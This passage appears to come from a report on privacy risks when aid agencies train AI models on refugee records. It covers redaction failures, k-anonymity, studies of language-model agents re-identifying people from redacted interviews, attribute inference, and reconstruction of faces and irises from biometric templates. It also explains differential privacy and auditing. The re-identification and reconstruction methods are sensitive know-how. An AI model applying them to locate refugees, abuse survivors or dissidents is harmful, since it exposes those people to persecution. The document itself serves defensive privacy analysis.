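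Presidio left 38% of the location mentions readable. Furukawa and Oprea say that nearly half survived, but that counts all 47% that Presidio failed to recognise as locations, some of which it masked under a wrong label, such as a person's name. The readable locations are a risk for anyone in a shelter or a camp, because the city was one of the two details that the same researchers could most easily extract from their fine-tuned models. Presidio also masked too much text as dates, with about seven in eight of its date masks covering something else, such as a dose of medicine or a postcode.

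Fine-tuning models on the scrubbed text hardly changed general measures of their writing quality, but the models also learned to write placeholders. When a user asked for something that needed personal details, such as an email to a doctor, only 64% of the medical answers and 85% of the legal ones were free of stray placeholders, compared with all of them without scrubbing. An agency would notice this problem immediately in a drafting assistant, but might not notice it at all in a model that gives yes-or-no answers. The Lebanese helpline's models trained on redacted calls and still became much better at finding the callers at highest risk.

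Tools that find identifying details well in one kind of text often do worse on another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model trained on one collection of American hospital notes that found only 39% of the names in another, where tools with name lists found 97%. Notes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh or Chad would differ from both collections far more than the two differ from each other, and a name list helps only to the extent that it covers the people in the files. The strongest language models might do better, but they mostly run on a company's servers, and data use agreements often forbid sending notes there.

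Published scores for redaction tools may also be too high, because a tool loses no points for missing an identifier that the answer key also misses. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the tools and the hand-marked answer keys had missed.

Masking more aggressively can distort the records. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports a physician review in which most of the passages a tool had masked by mistake changed the clinical meaning of the note. Zhao and Field (2025) note in *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* that a leftover name is easy to spot in redacted text. Some tools therefore replace real names with invented ones, so that a reader can't tell which names are real.

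### Why a story without names can still identify someone

Suppose a redacted interview from a camp of 40,000 people reveals that the speaker is a woman in her early thirties who comes from a certain district, has four children and trained as a midwife. The figures in this example are invented.

| Detail | Share of the remaining people who match | People who still match |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the camp | | 40,000 |
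| Woman | 50% | 20,000 |
| Aged 30 to 34 | 8% | 1,600 |
| From one district | 5% | 80 |
| Has four children | 15% | 12 |
| Trained as a midwife | 0.5% | 0.06 |

The last figure is less than one person, which means that somebody else with the speaker's description is unlikely. If each of the other 11 women in the second-to-last group has a 0.5% chance of being a midwife, the chance that none of them is a midwife is 0.995¹¹, or about 95%. None of the five details would be on a list of direct identifiers, but a camp official with a registration list could find her in a minute.

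Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, meaning that a woman from this district is no more likely than any other to have four children or to have trained as a midwife, but real details rarely are. If the district had the region's only midwifery school and one in six of its women had studied there, two of the 12 would match. The error can also go the other way. Women who trained for years may have had fewer children, which would make a 32-year-old midwife with four even rarer than the estimate suggests. The estimate is a rough guide, and an agency that holds the registration list can count the matching women instead.

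k-anonymity turns this count into a rule. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers that occurs in it is shared by at least k records. If a table of the camp's residents listed only sex, age band, district and number of children, this woman's record would be one of 12 that look alike. With a column for occupation, she would be alone, and k for the whole table would be 1, because the smallest group sets the value. The usual remedy is to make the details coarser, for instance by writing "health worker" for "midwife" and naming the province instead of the district, until no group is too small.

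Whether a group is too small to hide someone depends on who is looking. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of how much medical AI systems disclose about patients, matches the disclosed facts against a register of 205,504 hospital patients and treats a patient as re-identified if ten or fewer people in the register match. The threshold comes from the American Medicare agency, which doesn't publish counts below 11. It is sensible for hospital statistics, but a militia looking for one woman could easily question all 11 who match.

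American health-privacy law lets hospitals treat notes as de-identified once they have removed 18 listed kinds of identifier. This rule is hard to apply to written notes because their details aren't sorted into columns. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the rule suits tables but ignores how other details in a note correlate with identity. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* gives the example of a child with cancer who can be identified from the combination of a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment, even after every listed identifier has been removed.

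Boutet and Sénéchal (2025) try to apply k-anonymity to fine-tuning in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*. Their software treats any word that occurs in only one patient's records as an indirect identifier and excludes it from the words the model is trained to predict, so every word the model learns to predict occurs in at least two patients' records. They report better privacy with little loss of usefulness on medical reports. The method would catch the name of a tiny village but not the description of the midwife, because "midwife", "four" and "children" all occur in other people's files and only the combination is unique to her.

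### Language models that find the person

An investigator has always been able to work out who a redacted story is about, given enough time. Language models that can search the web have made this much easier.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model with web search matched seven of the 24 to specific publications with very high confidence. Li checked the matches by hand and rejected one. Some of the remaining six publications were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

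Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That may be a fair answer for consenting professionals, although the interviewer had assured the general-workforce participants that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally. An aid agency could hardly give the same answer about a refugee's file.

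*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and mostly gave no answer for the rest. When the researchers tried 33 of the Anthropic scientists, the agent named 11. Nine of those seemed right, but nobody can fully confirm them because the scientists' real identities are not public.

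In another test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, their method found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method that didn't use language models found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. They argue that testing on the first group inflates the share of people found but not the reliability of the answers, because a careful attacker has no reason to guess more often about someone who is hard to find. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it on people who were hiding.

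Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used invented interviews so that they could check whether each identification was correct. They took 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and had a language model write an interview that each might have given. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The researchers removed all personal names and tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best identified 47 to 48% of the people. Three models with publicly downloadable weights identified 15 to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

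The researchers then tested redaction on 143 interviews, chosen from those that at least one model had solved. Presidio masked the remaining organisations, places and other named items, and the models' average success fell from 75% to 62%. At least one model still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The masks had changed fewer than one character in 200, because most of what identified people was ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years. These percentages are for interviews known to be vulnerable. Among all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, the researchers could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%.

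Of the matches that the six strongest models labelled as high confidence, 89 to 97% were correct, so an attacker doesn't need to check each answer by hand. Models also improved quickly. On the same 143 interviews, before the extra masking, a small model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people and one from July 2026 identified 95%.

Court decisions looked much safer in the only comparable test. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found that models could often identify the subjects of Wikipedia articles with the names masked, but struggled with anonymised decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They judged the risk to be minimal in the vast majority of cases. The models they tested are now three years old, so the result is much less reassuring now. One likely reason for it still applies, which is that most parties to lawsuits lack the public trail that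 people with Wikipedia pages have left. There seems to be no published test of this kind on asylum decisions.

Most people in an aid registration table have no LinkedIn profile or published thesis, and a web search would find nothing about them. But some of the people in most danger, such as journalists, activists and union officials, do have a public trail. In a simulation on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues found that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, their method could identify about 9% of those who did, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed would be correct. A persecuting state also has better sources than the web. It can compare a person's story with its population register, school records and police files, none of which the researchers could use.

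All of these experiments gave the attacker the whole text. Someone who has a model but not the redacted interviews it was fine-tuned on would first have to extract enough of a person's story to try to identify them, which is much harder.

### Many notes about one person

A social worker may write hundreds of notes about one client, and together they can identify the client even if no single note does. Suppose three redacted notes concern the woman in the camp. One gives her age band and home district, which match 80 women. Another mentions her four children, which matches 3,000 women if the 15% holds across the camp. The third says she is a trained midwife, which matches 100. An attacker who knows that all three notes are about the same woman can again narrow the search to one person.

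Lermen and colleagues measured this effect by matching Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with the same users' comments in specialised ones, using only the films the users had discussed. At a threshold where 90% of matches were correct, they correctly matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Redaction tools mostly ignore what a person's records reveal when combined. *TIDE 2.0* points out that the open tools for clinical notes can't detect this because they process one note at a time. *PrivMeSA* does combine facts from all the messages about a hospital visit before it counts matching patients, which is closer to what an agency would need. Some systems also replace a person's name with the same code or invented name in every note so that researchers can follow a case over time, but this also shows an attacker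 which notes to combine.

Long files also give a tool more chances to fail. Suppose it catches 99% of names and a client's name occurs once in each of 300 notes. If the misses are random, the tool has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching every mention, and it misses three on average. But the misses are probably not random, because a tool that doesn't recognise a Rohingya or Tigrinya name will tend to miss it repeatedly. It might therefore mask most clients' names completely but leave a few clients' names throughout the training data, where repetition can help the model memorise them.

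### Harm to a whole village or ethnic group

Redacted records can still reveal facts that endanger a whole group. If an agency fine-tuned a model on 300 redacted interviews from the area around the invented village of Tessarin, and 90 of the speakers mentioned that families there hid army deserters, a user who asked the model about Tessarin might well learn this. An army could then punish the village without knowing anyone's name.

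The cause here is a general pattern that the model has learned, as it should, rather than memorization. By Feldman's test, which compares training with and without a given record, no single interview matters, because the other 89 would teach the model the same thing. For the same reason, removing names would not help, and neither would differential privacy for individuals, which limits only how much one person's data can change the model.

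k-anonymity has a similar gap. The 12 women in the camp who share an age band, a district and a number of children are hidden among each other. If all 12 are in the files because soldiers raped them, anyone who knows that a neighbour fits the description and is in the files also knows what happened to her.

Telkamp and Hulsebos argue for a broader idea of sensitive data that covers such cases, including the coordinates of hospitals, which are harmless in one country but a list of targets in another. With experts from the UN data centre, they prepared nine invented tables with sensitive information and 14 real ones without it. GPT-4o mini flagged all nine sensitive tables, but also about ten harmless ones. When they gave it the rules that aid organisations had agreed for sharing data in the country concerned, it still flagged all nine, and the false alarms fell to about four. The test is very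 small, and the rules help only where somebody has written them and kept them up to date.

An agency could also remove the names of places and ethnic groups from the training text. But whoever plans water supplies or protection patrols needs to know which villages people fled and why, so without these details there is often no reason to train the model.

### Rewriting instead of masking

Redaction stops the simplest attacks. An abusive former husband who can only type his ex-wife's name into a finished tool will get nothing if her name was never in the training data. The attack that revealed HIV diagnoses to someone holding an appointment reminder relied on names and dates that the researchers had left in the notes. Removing those details takes little money or skill, and most relatives and local officials would probably then give up. But the redacted records are not anonymous, because a state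 that can match stories against a register could still identify people.

Newer methods also try to disguise identifying details in the story. Wen and Li replaced these with plausible false ones, such as a different city or employer. Changing fewer than 1% of the characters in the text cut the models' average success on the 143 interviews from 75% to 34%. Several models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details can also lead an attacker to a stranger who happens to fit them, and someone hunting a dissident may not check that they have the right person.

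In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) present software that uses a language model to find the passages that could identify a speaker, then rewrites only those in vaguer terms. A separate check measures how much useful content survives. They tested the software on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that they had linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Three models then tried to identify the speakers, and the table gives the range of their results. The last column shows how many facts about the speakers and their views a reader could still recover.

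| Method | Speakers still identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One request to a language model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One request to a language model, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| An earlier rewriting method | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| The new method | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76% |

Detailed instructions did worse than brief ones, probably because they also listed what to preserve. So a caseworker who gives a chatbot careful instructions to anonymise a transcript but keep everything important may get very little protection. The new method worked about as well with open models that an agency could run on its own computers, so the agency would not have to send transcripts to an outside company. But the method offers no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger model could identify people these three missed.

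Losing a quarter of the information may be acceptable for a study of attitudes to AI, but not for a child-protection file in which the exact order of events matters. The loss might matter less for fine-tuning, since a model that sorts calls by risk may not need the caller's occupation. That is a guess, because neither study trained a model on the rewritten text.

Much of the improvement came from changing which details the software hid. With a fixed list of eight, such as age, occupation and place of birth, the same software left 3 to 14 speakers identifiable. It did better when it searched each interview for other details that could identify that speaker. In aid records, those details might be a brother's wedding or a school by a canal, which somebody from the same town would probably recognise sooner than software would.

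## What can leak from models trained on registration tables and biometrics?

Besides filling in the registration table, an officer usually takes a photograph of each person, and often fingerprints or an iris scan. Agencies train models on these data too, but most of these models are much smaller than a chatbot and don't write sentences. One might score a household, another might recommend a region to settle in, and a third might check whether two pictures show the same person. These models can't output a case note, but somebody could use one to infer a field they can't see or to reconstruct a person's face.

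### Models that score and place households

Since 2016, the UN refugee agency and the World Food Programme (WFP) have used statistical formulas to decide which Syrian refugees in Lebanon get cash. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes one for allocating over $380 million of aid a year. The researchers used each family's identifier to link three files: a survey of what 4,364 households spent, the refugee agency's registration database, and records of the aid each family received. They fitted a formula that predicts spending per person mainly from registration data, such as age, sex, education, former occupation and home region. The database also covers medical conditions and relationships within the family, and the researchers withheld details of some questions because the answers are sensitive.

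The formula classes a household as severely vulnerable if it predicts that the household spends less than $87 per person a month. About 31% of the households it selected actually spent more than that, and it missed 27% of those that spent less. A survey of every household's possessions would have done only about two percentage points better and cost far more. According to WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026), a notice to refugees in Lebanon, the two agencies again used a formula to help choose families for June to August 2026, this time without an appeal procedure.

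Other models predict where a refugee is most likely to find work. The best evidence that they help comes from Switzerland, where the asylum authority tested a tool called GeoMatch on 2,000 cases, each a person or a family. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that refugees in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years, and that a GeoMatch recommendation added 2.2 percentage points. The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, after the pandemic. GeoMatch used only sex, age, marital status, household size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. Its developers retrained it about every three months on the newest records. An ethics board waived the requirement for the refugees' consent because the trial was part of routine placement and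 used administrative records.

American tools use more sensitive data. The resettlement agency HIAS has used one called Annie MOORE since 2017, according to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021). *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) lists health indicators and household structure among the tool's inputs.

Some models predict the welfare of places instead of households. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (2026) describes one that estimates living standards in refugee settlements in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia from satellite images. Its developers fine-tuned it on household survey data, but users see only estimates for areas. An army could still misuse these estimates.

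### Learning a hidden field

In attribute inference, someone who already knows a few facts about a person uses a model to learn another. It is hard to tell whether the result is a leak about that person or an ordinary statistical guess that would be just as good if the person had never registered.

Suppose a model predicts whether a household qualifies for cash, and one of its inputs is whether the father was detained before he fled. A militia knows a man's age, home district and number of children, and can see that his family receives cash. Among men like him, 60% were detained. An auditor playing the militia's part compares how probable the model rates the known outcome, cash, under each possible value of the hidden field. If the answer is 90% for "detained" and 60% for "not detained", the chance that he was detained is:

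$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.54}{0.78} \approx 69\%$$

The militia's estimate has risen from 60% to 69%, but this doesn't show that the model leaked anything from his record. To find out, the auditor has to repeat the calculation with a model trained without his record, as in Feldman's test for memorization. The table gives the results for him and for a second man, whose household is the only one of its kind in the data. All the figures are invented.

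| Household | Guess without any model | Guess with a model trained without his record | Guess with a model trained on his record | Effect of his record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 68% | 69% | 1 point |
| Only one of its kind | 60% | 64% | 88% | 24 points |

Nearly all of what the militia learns about the first man comes from other refugees' records, so deleting his own record would not help him. The second man would be much safer if his record were deleted.

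*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) shows how often researchers have failed to compare an attack's success on people in the training data with its success on people outside it. In one of its examples, an attack guesses the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attack reveals nothing about anyone in the data. A well-known 2014 study concluded that a model for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin exposed patients' genetic markers, because an attacker with the model did 22% better than one who knew only how common each marker was. But the attack worked almost as well on patients outside the training data, and the improvement over that baseline was 3%.

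The US Census Bureau made a similar mistake when it argued that outsiders could infer people's race and ethnicity from its 2010 statistics. Francis showed in 2022 that an attacker would do better by guessing that everyone belonged to the majority group in their census block. The bureau then looked only at people who differed from their block's majority, and could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for a small set of them, about 0.3% of the population. Most of the apparent risk therefore disappeared with the proper comparison, but some remained for members of local minorities.

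In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested how much a model adds to what an attacker could guess without it. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which operation a patient had. Their simulated attacker looked for Hispanic patients among 10,000 of those records with ethnicity hidden. About 28% of patients were Hispanic. The attacker had complete records of some similar patients to learn from. The table shows how often the attacker was right about the 100 patients it was most sure of.

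| Similar records the attacker had | Without the model | With the model's answers | With the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

A state with a good population register corresponds to the first row and would gain almost nothing from the model. An armed group with little data is closer to the last row, where having the weights doubled the success rate because the model supplied statistics that the attacker lacked. Neither training with differential privacy nor removing the most vulnerable records prevented this, because the attacker mostly used patterns across all the patients.

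Researchers disagree about whether a model breaches privacy when it helps someone infer facts about a person whose data it wasn't trained on. Francis and Wagner hold that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of somebody who isn't in it. Jayaraman and Evans argue that it should count as a risk if a model lets somebody make a better guess about an individual, whether or not that person's data were used. The second view seems right for an aid agency, since a militia could learn from the model which kinds of households usually include a former detainee and use this against people who were never in the training data. This risk needs a different remedy from the leak of training records. The agency would have to leave the detention field out of the model or keep the model away from the militia.

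The Lebanese formula has a modest number of weights, set using a survey that, by a rough calculation, included only about one in fifty registered households. The formula can't hold anything about the others. But its scores still reveal patterns. Women headed 46% of households near the bottom of predicted spending and 16% of those near the top, so someone who sees a low score can better guess whether a woman lives without a husband.

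Placement models probably retain more about individuals, because they train on past arrivals generally rather than on a small sample. GeoMatch has a separate model for each of Switzerland's 26 cantons, and several small cantons receive less than 1% of placements. Numbers are also small in the United States, where the agency studied in *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (2024) resettled 3,819 cases through 45 local affiliates in 2015, an average of about 85 each. Many combinations of nationality, language and family size must occur only once at that scale.

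The newest general-purpose models for tables may be the riskiest. They need no training on an agency's data because they use its whole table as context when they make a prediction. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reports a membership test on two of them, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, using a public maternal health dataset. The test was close to perfect for the records most vulnerable to it. An agency that gave a partner a working copy of such a model would normally have to send the table too.

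### What a biometric system stores

A face recognition model converts a photograph into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called a template. Its developers train it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar templates. At registration the system stores the template, and when somebody returns it computes a new one and measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

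If the similarity score s is above a threshold, the system declares a match. The false accept rate is the share of strangers it wrongly accepts at that threshold. Iris systems often store a string of ones and zeros that describes the texture of the iris, and many fingerprint systems store the points where ridges end or split.

Eurodac, the European Union's asylum database, uses fingerprints to check whether an applicant has already applied in another country. The UN refugee agency uses biometrics to avoid registering the same person twice. In Lebanon, the World Food Programme requires families to pass a biometric check to keep their cash cards valid. Such systems can also find missing people. *Artificial Intelligence* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of a Red Cross handbook on data protection, cites a report that an Indian trial matched nearly 3,000 missing children with photographs from children's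 homes in four days.

### Rebuilding a face or an iris

Template reconstruction can turn a template back into a picture, though many organisations store templates instead of photographs partly because a list of numbers looks harmless. Researchers compute the templates of a large set of public photographs and train a second model to turn templates into photographs. They can then apply this model to a template whose photograph they have never seen.

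Shen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LBFTI*, trained separate parts of their model to draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin before combining them. They checked whether each rebuilt face matched other photographs of the same person, as a hostile party with an old identity card would need it to. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used an existing image generator and checked whether four other recognition systems accepted the results. Some of the systems they attacked are marketed as protecting privacy, but the protection mostly disguises the photograph and leaves the template exposed.

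*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needed no stolen template, only the similarity scores that a system returned for 100 test pictures. The attack aimed to produce a face that the system would accept as the registered person. The researchers did not test whether that face matched other photographs.

The survey *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024) gives the most complete figures for irises, comparing two methods of rebuilding an iris image from its stored code.

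| Starting point | Test | False accept rate | Rebuilt images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face template (Shen and colleagues) | Other photographs of the same person, everyday pictures | 0.1% | 95% |
| Face template (Shen and colleagues) | Other photographs of the same person, often years apart | 0.1% | 33% |
| Face template, ordinary systems (Han and colleagues) | Average over four other systems | 1% | 77 to 84% |
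| Face template, "privacy-preserving" systems (Han and colleagues) | Average over four other systems | 1% | 68 to 84% |
| 100 similarity scores (Kim and colleagues) | Amazon Rekognition at a threshold of 99, as Amazon advises for police use | Not given | 93% |
| Iris code (*Reversing the Irreversible*) | Two methods in up to four scenarios | 0.01% | 85 to 100% |

The first two rows come from the same method, and the second is probably the better guide for refugees, because a persecuting state may have only a passport photograph from ten years earlier, and children's faces change quickly. However, registration photographs are usually taken from the front in decent light, which might make them easier to reconstruct than snapshots.

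False accepts, where a system matches a face to the wrong person, limit what an attacker can do with a rebuilt face. If a state compared a rebuilt face with a million photographs in its population register at a false accept rate of 0.1%, it would match about 1,000 strangers, and possibly the right person. If it knew the person's sex, rough age and home district, and only 2,000 people fitted, it would match about two strangers. A stolen registration table would supply those details. Stricter settings are not a complete defence. Kim and colleagues also attacked open-source systems set to accept one stranger in a million, and succeeded 33 to 89% of the time.

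The face results come from public collections of web photographs, many of which show celebrities. The collection behind the 95% figure covers 5,749 people, and the one behind the 33% figure covers only 568. The iris evidence is more limited. *Resist* (2020) reports good reconstructions from three kinds of iris template, though templates made by neural networks were harder to reverse than those made by an older filtering method. But *Fingerprint Template Invertibility* (2022) points out that the models behind that result were trained on irises from only 356 people.

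None of these attacks on tables or biometrics used humanitarian data. The studies in Lebanon and Switzerland used refugees' records, but they measured how well the models worked, not what the models leaked.

### Why the template database is the weaker point

Model inversion is an attack on the recognition model itself and needs no stored templates. *Robust Privacy* (2026) defines it as a search for inputs that resemble typical examples of the training data. The attack is most worrying for a model trained to tell a fixed set of people apart, because each person has their own output and an attacker can search for the face that produces that output most strongly.

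Developers usually train current face recognition models on photographs of people other than the refugees an agency will register. The agency then registers each refugee by computing and storing a template of their face. This doesn't change the model's weights, so they contain nothing about people registered later. The database has an entry for every registered person, typically linked to a registration number, so in an ordinary system it is clearly a greater privacy risk than the model.

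A thief may be able to identify someone without reconstructing an image from a template. With the database, the same recognition software and a photograph of a dissident, the thief can compute the dissident's template and look for the closest entry. Reconstruction matters mainly when the thief's software is different, because templates from two systems usually can't be compared directly, but an image works in any system. If the agency also keeps the original photographs and scans, as on the devices captured in Afghanistan, the thief already has the images.

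An agency might fine-tune a face recognition model on its own registration photographs, for instance because the model performs badly on children or on faces from one region. The weights would then depend on the registered people's faces, and a partner who received only the model could try membership tests or inversion on it. How much the partner would recover is uncertain, but fine-tuning would add a risk that storing templates alone does not create.

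## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy limits how much a whole record, or everything the records contain about one person, can influence the finished model. The limit holds whatever the record contains and whatever the observer already knows, so nobody has to decide which details are dangerous. Redaction requires that decision, and nobody can list everything that a neighbour or a security service might recognise.

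### The definition

Suppose an agency trains a model with the chemistry teacher's interview among its records, and then trains another without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of possible models. In words, any result that training might produce with her interview is almost as likely without it. D and D′ can also swap places, so the model can't give strong evidence that she is absent either.

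Epsilon (ε) sets how much the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0.1, one can be at most 1.1 times the other, and at ε = 8, almost 3,000 times. Delta (δ) is an allowance for cases where that limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one of 1,000 records at random would satisfy the definition with a δ of about 1 in 1,000. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice of setting δ well below one divided by the number of people.

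The meaning of ε is easiest to see with δ = 0, or "pure" differential privacy. An attacker who learns something from a model multiplies the odds that a person was in the data, and differential privacy caps that multiplier at e^ε. If the attacker starts with a probability p, the highest probability they can reach is:

$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{p\,e^{\varepsilon} + 1 - p}$$

The table applies this to one of the security service's 1,000 suspects, each of whom had a 5% chance of being in the agency's data.

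| ε | Largest multiplier of the odds | Highest chance the service can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 4 | 55 | 74% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.4% |

At ε = 1, the service would learn little about anyone. At ε = 8, a common choice in language model research, the guarantee alone does not rule out the service becoming nearly certain about someone.

Differential privacy's bound still holds if a thief takes the model's weights and queries them without limit, compares them with the public base model or trains them further, as long as the thief has no other access to the records. No other safeguard discussed so far works as well once a model has left the agency's control. However, each new model trained on the same records weakens the guarantee. If an agency retrains four times at ε = 1, the simplest calculation gives a person whose file is used every time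 a guarantee of only ε = 4, and an attacker's 5% suspicion could rise to 74%.

### Private training, step by step

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describe the standard method, which changes ordinary training in a few places.

1. **Sample.** The program picks a random batch of examples, ideally by giving each example the same small chance of selection. An observer can't then know which steps used a given record.
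2. **Clip.** The program computes the gradient, the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss, separately for each example. If a gradient is longer than a set limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
3. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size. It then updates the weights with the result.
4. **Account.** A separate program, the accountant, works out the total ε from the amount of noise, the sampling rate, the number of steps and the chosen δ.

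Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla \ell(\theta; x)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where B is the batch size and σ, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise. An improbable name such as Ozvar pulls hard on the weights in ordinary training. Here clipping limits the pull, and the noise hides most of what remains. A pattern that thousands of notes share survives, because their pulls add up and the noise doesn't grow with them.

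The accountant's ε is valid only if its assumptions hold. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models with the same calculated ε of 1.99. For one of them, that figure was not a valid guarantee, because the program could not bound each example's effect separately with the loss function used. Developers also usually try many settings on the private records and keep the best. Hu and colleagues tried up to 60 combinations in some experiments and, like earlier researchers, did not count the privacy lost in that search toward ε.

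### Why a few thousand records are not enough

Hiding one record's influence takes the same amount of noise whether there are 1,000 records or a million, but the useful signal grows with the number of records. The next table gives the typical length of the noise for an adapter of a million numbers, trained for 100 steps on the whole dataset each time, with δ at 1 in 100,000. If C is 1, the averaged gradient can't be longer than 1.

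| Records | Noise at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 383 | 97 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 19 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 200,000 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The noise points in no consistent direction, so much of it cancels out over many steps, and training can succeed even when the noise is longer than the gradient. But the first row matches the size of the Lebanese helpline's dataset, and its noise, nearly 100 times as long as the signal, would probably leave little for the model to learn. Smaller batches would change the figures but not the pattern. The table shows why developers choose ε = 8, which cuts the noise to about a sixth. Adapters also help, because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. Fine-tuning all the weights of a billion-weight model would add noise about 30 times as long as with an adapter.

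Developers sometimes pad a small dataset with public text. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to learn from 355 new Wikipedia articles. They mixed these with 20,000 others because differentially private training needs large datasets and batches. Padding makes training more stable, but it can't strengthen the signal from the agency's own records.

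### Why models trained at ε = 8 often pass tests

Attacks on models trained with ε = 8 often fail, even though that value allows near certainty, partly because ε is an upper limit for the worst case. The usual calculation assumes an observer who sees every noisy step of training and targets the most exposed record possible. A real attacker gets only the finished model. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) proposes a rougher estimate for this situation, which predicted fairly well how much leakage tests could detect, including in a Gemma 2 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on dialogues with differential privacy.

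Another reason is that many secrets are hard to guess. Under pure differential privacy, an attacker choosing among N equally likely values has at most an e^ε/N chance of being right. For a phone number with a million possible values, that is 0.3% even at ε = 8. For a woman in one of a dozen shelters, the limit is 23% at ε = 1, and at ε = 8 the formula sets no limit. A weak guarantee can therefore stop somebody from extracting a phone number while doing little to stop a husband who has a list of shelters. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) reports a test with a hard-to-guess secret, in which GPT-2 was trained on a sentence ending in a random token. At ε = 6, an attacker's advantage over guessing could in theory be at most about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulated attacks did much worse.

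Researchers measure the gap between the limit and the reality by auditing. An auditor runs a membership test on the trained model and converts its error rates into the smallest ε that could be consistent with them. *SnapAudit* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{audit}} = \ln\frac{\text{true positive rate} - \delta}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

To allow for chance, the auditor uses a low estimate of the true positive rate and a high estimate of the false positive rate. If a test flagged 10% of members and 1% of non-members, the audited ε would be about ln 10 = 2.3, so a developer who had promised ε = 1 would have made a mistake. An audit can only prove that a model leaks at least a certain amount, and a better attack may prove more. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports estimates for image models several times higher than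 earlier ones, from better-designed canaries alone.

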